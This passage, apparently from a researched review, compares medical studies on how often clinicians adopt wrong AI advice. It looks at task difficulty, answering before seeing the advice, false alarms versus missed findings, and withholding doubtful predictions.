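Clinicians might follow wrong advice more often on cases they find difficult. Four rows concern problems that the software failed to flag, with unaided miss rates of 3% for the chest X-rays, 29% for Taib's mammograms, 49% for the prescribing students and 54% for Alberdi's mammograms. The shares moved broadly rise with difficulty, at 31%, 45%, 56% and 54% respectively. The increases in miss rates were similar, at 25 to 32 percentage points. But the clinicians, tasks and software all differed, and the chest X-ray radiologists received an explicit "normal"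 while the others only saw no warning.

Difficulty also doesn't explain the differences between other pairs of studies. Rainey's radiographers and Tsai's residents had similar error rates without AI, 38% and 35%, but when the AI was wrong, the radiographers' rate rose by 5 points and the residents' by 33. The radiographers gave their own answers before seeing the AI's, and their software made so many mistakes that they may have stopped trusting it.

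Comparisons within a single study give better evidence that a clinician's own uncertainty matters. When the AI disagreed with them, the skin experts in Tschandl's study changed 54% of their hesitant answers and 30% of their confident ones. Training may also matter, even when unaided accuracy is similar. In *Selective Prediction*, wrong advice lowered accuracy from 68% to 45% among advanced practice providers (such as nurse practitioners and physician assistants) and from 64% to 58% among physicians, though the margins of error were wide. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* also found studies in which experts and more self-confident clinicians were less likely to follow wrong advice.

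Tsai's residents agreed with real machine errors about twice as often as the Brno fellows agreed with invented ones, which fits the expectation that plausible wrong answers should be more persuasive. But accuracy fell by about eight points in both experiments, and the high share of wrong proposals in Brno also confounds the comparison.

The physicians in Chanda's study abandoned correct answers far more often when a source seemed to support the wrong one, but the researchers did not assign the sources at random.

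### Answering first

Across studies, clinicians seem less likely to adopt incorrect advice if they commit to an answer before seeing it. Among those who answered first, the share swayed by the advice was 8% for Rainey's radiographers, 14% for Küper's dermatologists and 35% for Chanda's physicians. In most of the experiments that showed advice from the start, the share was above 45%.

The Milan mammography experiment, which tested both orders with the same six radiologists, gives little support to this. According to AuntMinnieEurope, the two least experienced radiologists followed wrong advice in 41.7% of cases when they saw it before their own reading and 38.3% when they saw it after. For the two most experienced, the rates were 30.0% and 28.3%. The true difference may be smaller, because only the rates for advice seen first include cases where the radiologist would have made the same error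 unaided.

The contrast between studies may therefore have other causes, such as the poor software in Rainey's experiment and the slider in Küper's. In the six experiments that Cabitza and colleagues pooled, all participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, and five of the AI systems were about 80% accurate. Yet the share of disagreements in which clinicians adopted the AI's answer ranged from 13% (radiologists reading knee MRI scans) to 44% (orthopedic specialists reading spinal X-rays). The spinal study had only seven participants and 12 images, but a threefold difference between experiments that used the same procedure suggests that the order of answering has only a minor influence.

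### False alarms and silence

Taib's readers missed far more cancers when the software left them unmarked, but recalled fewer of the healthy women it had flagged. The chest X-ray experiment found the opposite, with false alarms changing 71% of the decisions they could have changed and false "normal" results changing 31%. In the prescribing experiment, the two kinds of error were about equally persuasive, at 61% and 56%.

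The downside of obeying an alarm may explain part of the disagreement, but in all three experiments the false alarms and the misses concerned different patients or drugs. The alarms in Taib's experiment could also do little harm, and Lyell's students always encountered false and missing alerts together.

Sometimes an AI makes only one kind of error, so people can adopt only that kind. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* removed the doubtful images and corrected the labels, and every remaining case of over-reliance was a missed abnormality. The AI had raised no false alarms on the images that were left, so this result doesn't show that people resist them.

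Withholding doubtful predictions is one way to avoid giving wrong advice. In *Selective Prediction*, this restored clinicians' accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong to 62%, close to the 63% they achieved alone. It also made them miss more diagnoses, perhaps because some took the lack of a prediction to mean that nothing was wrong.
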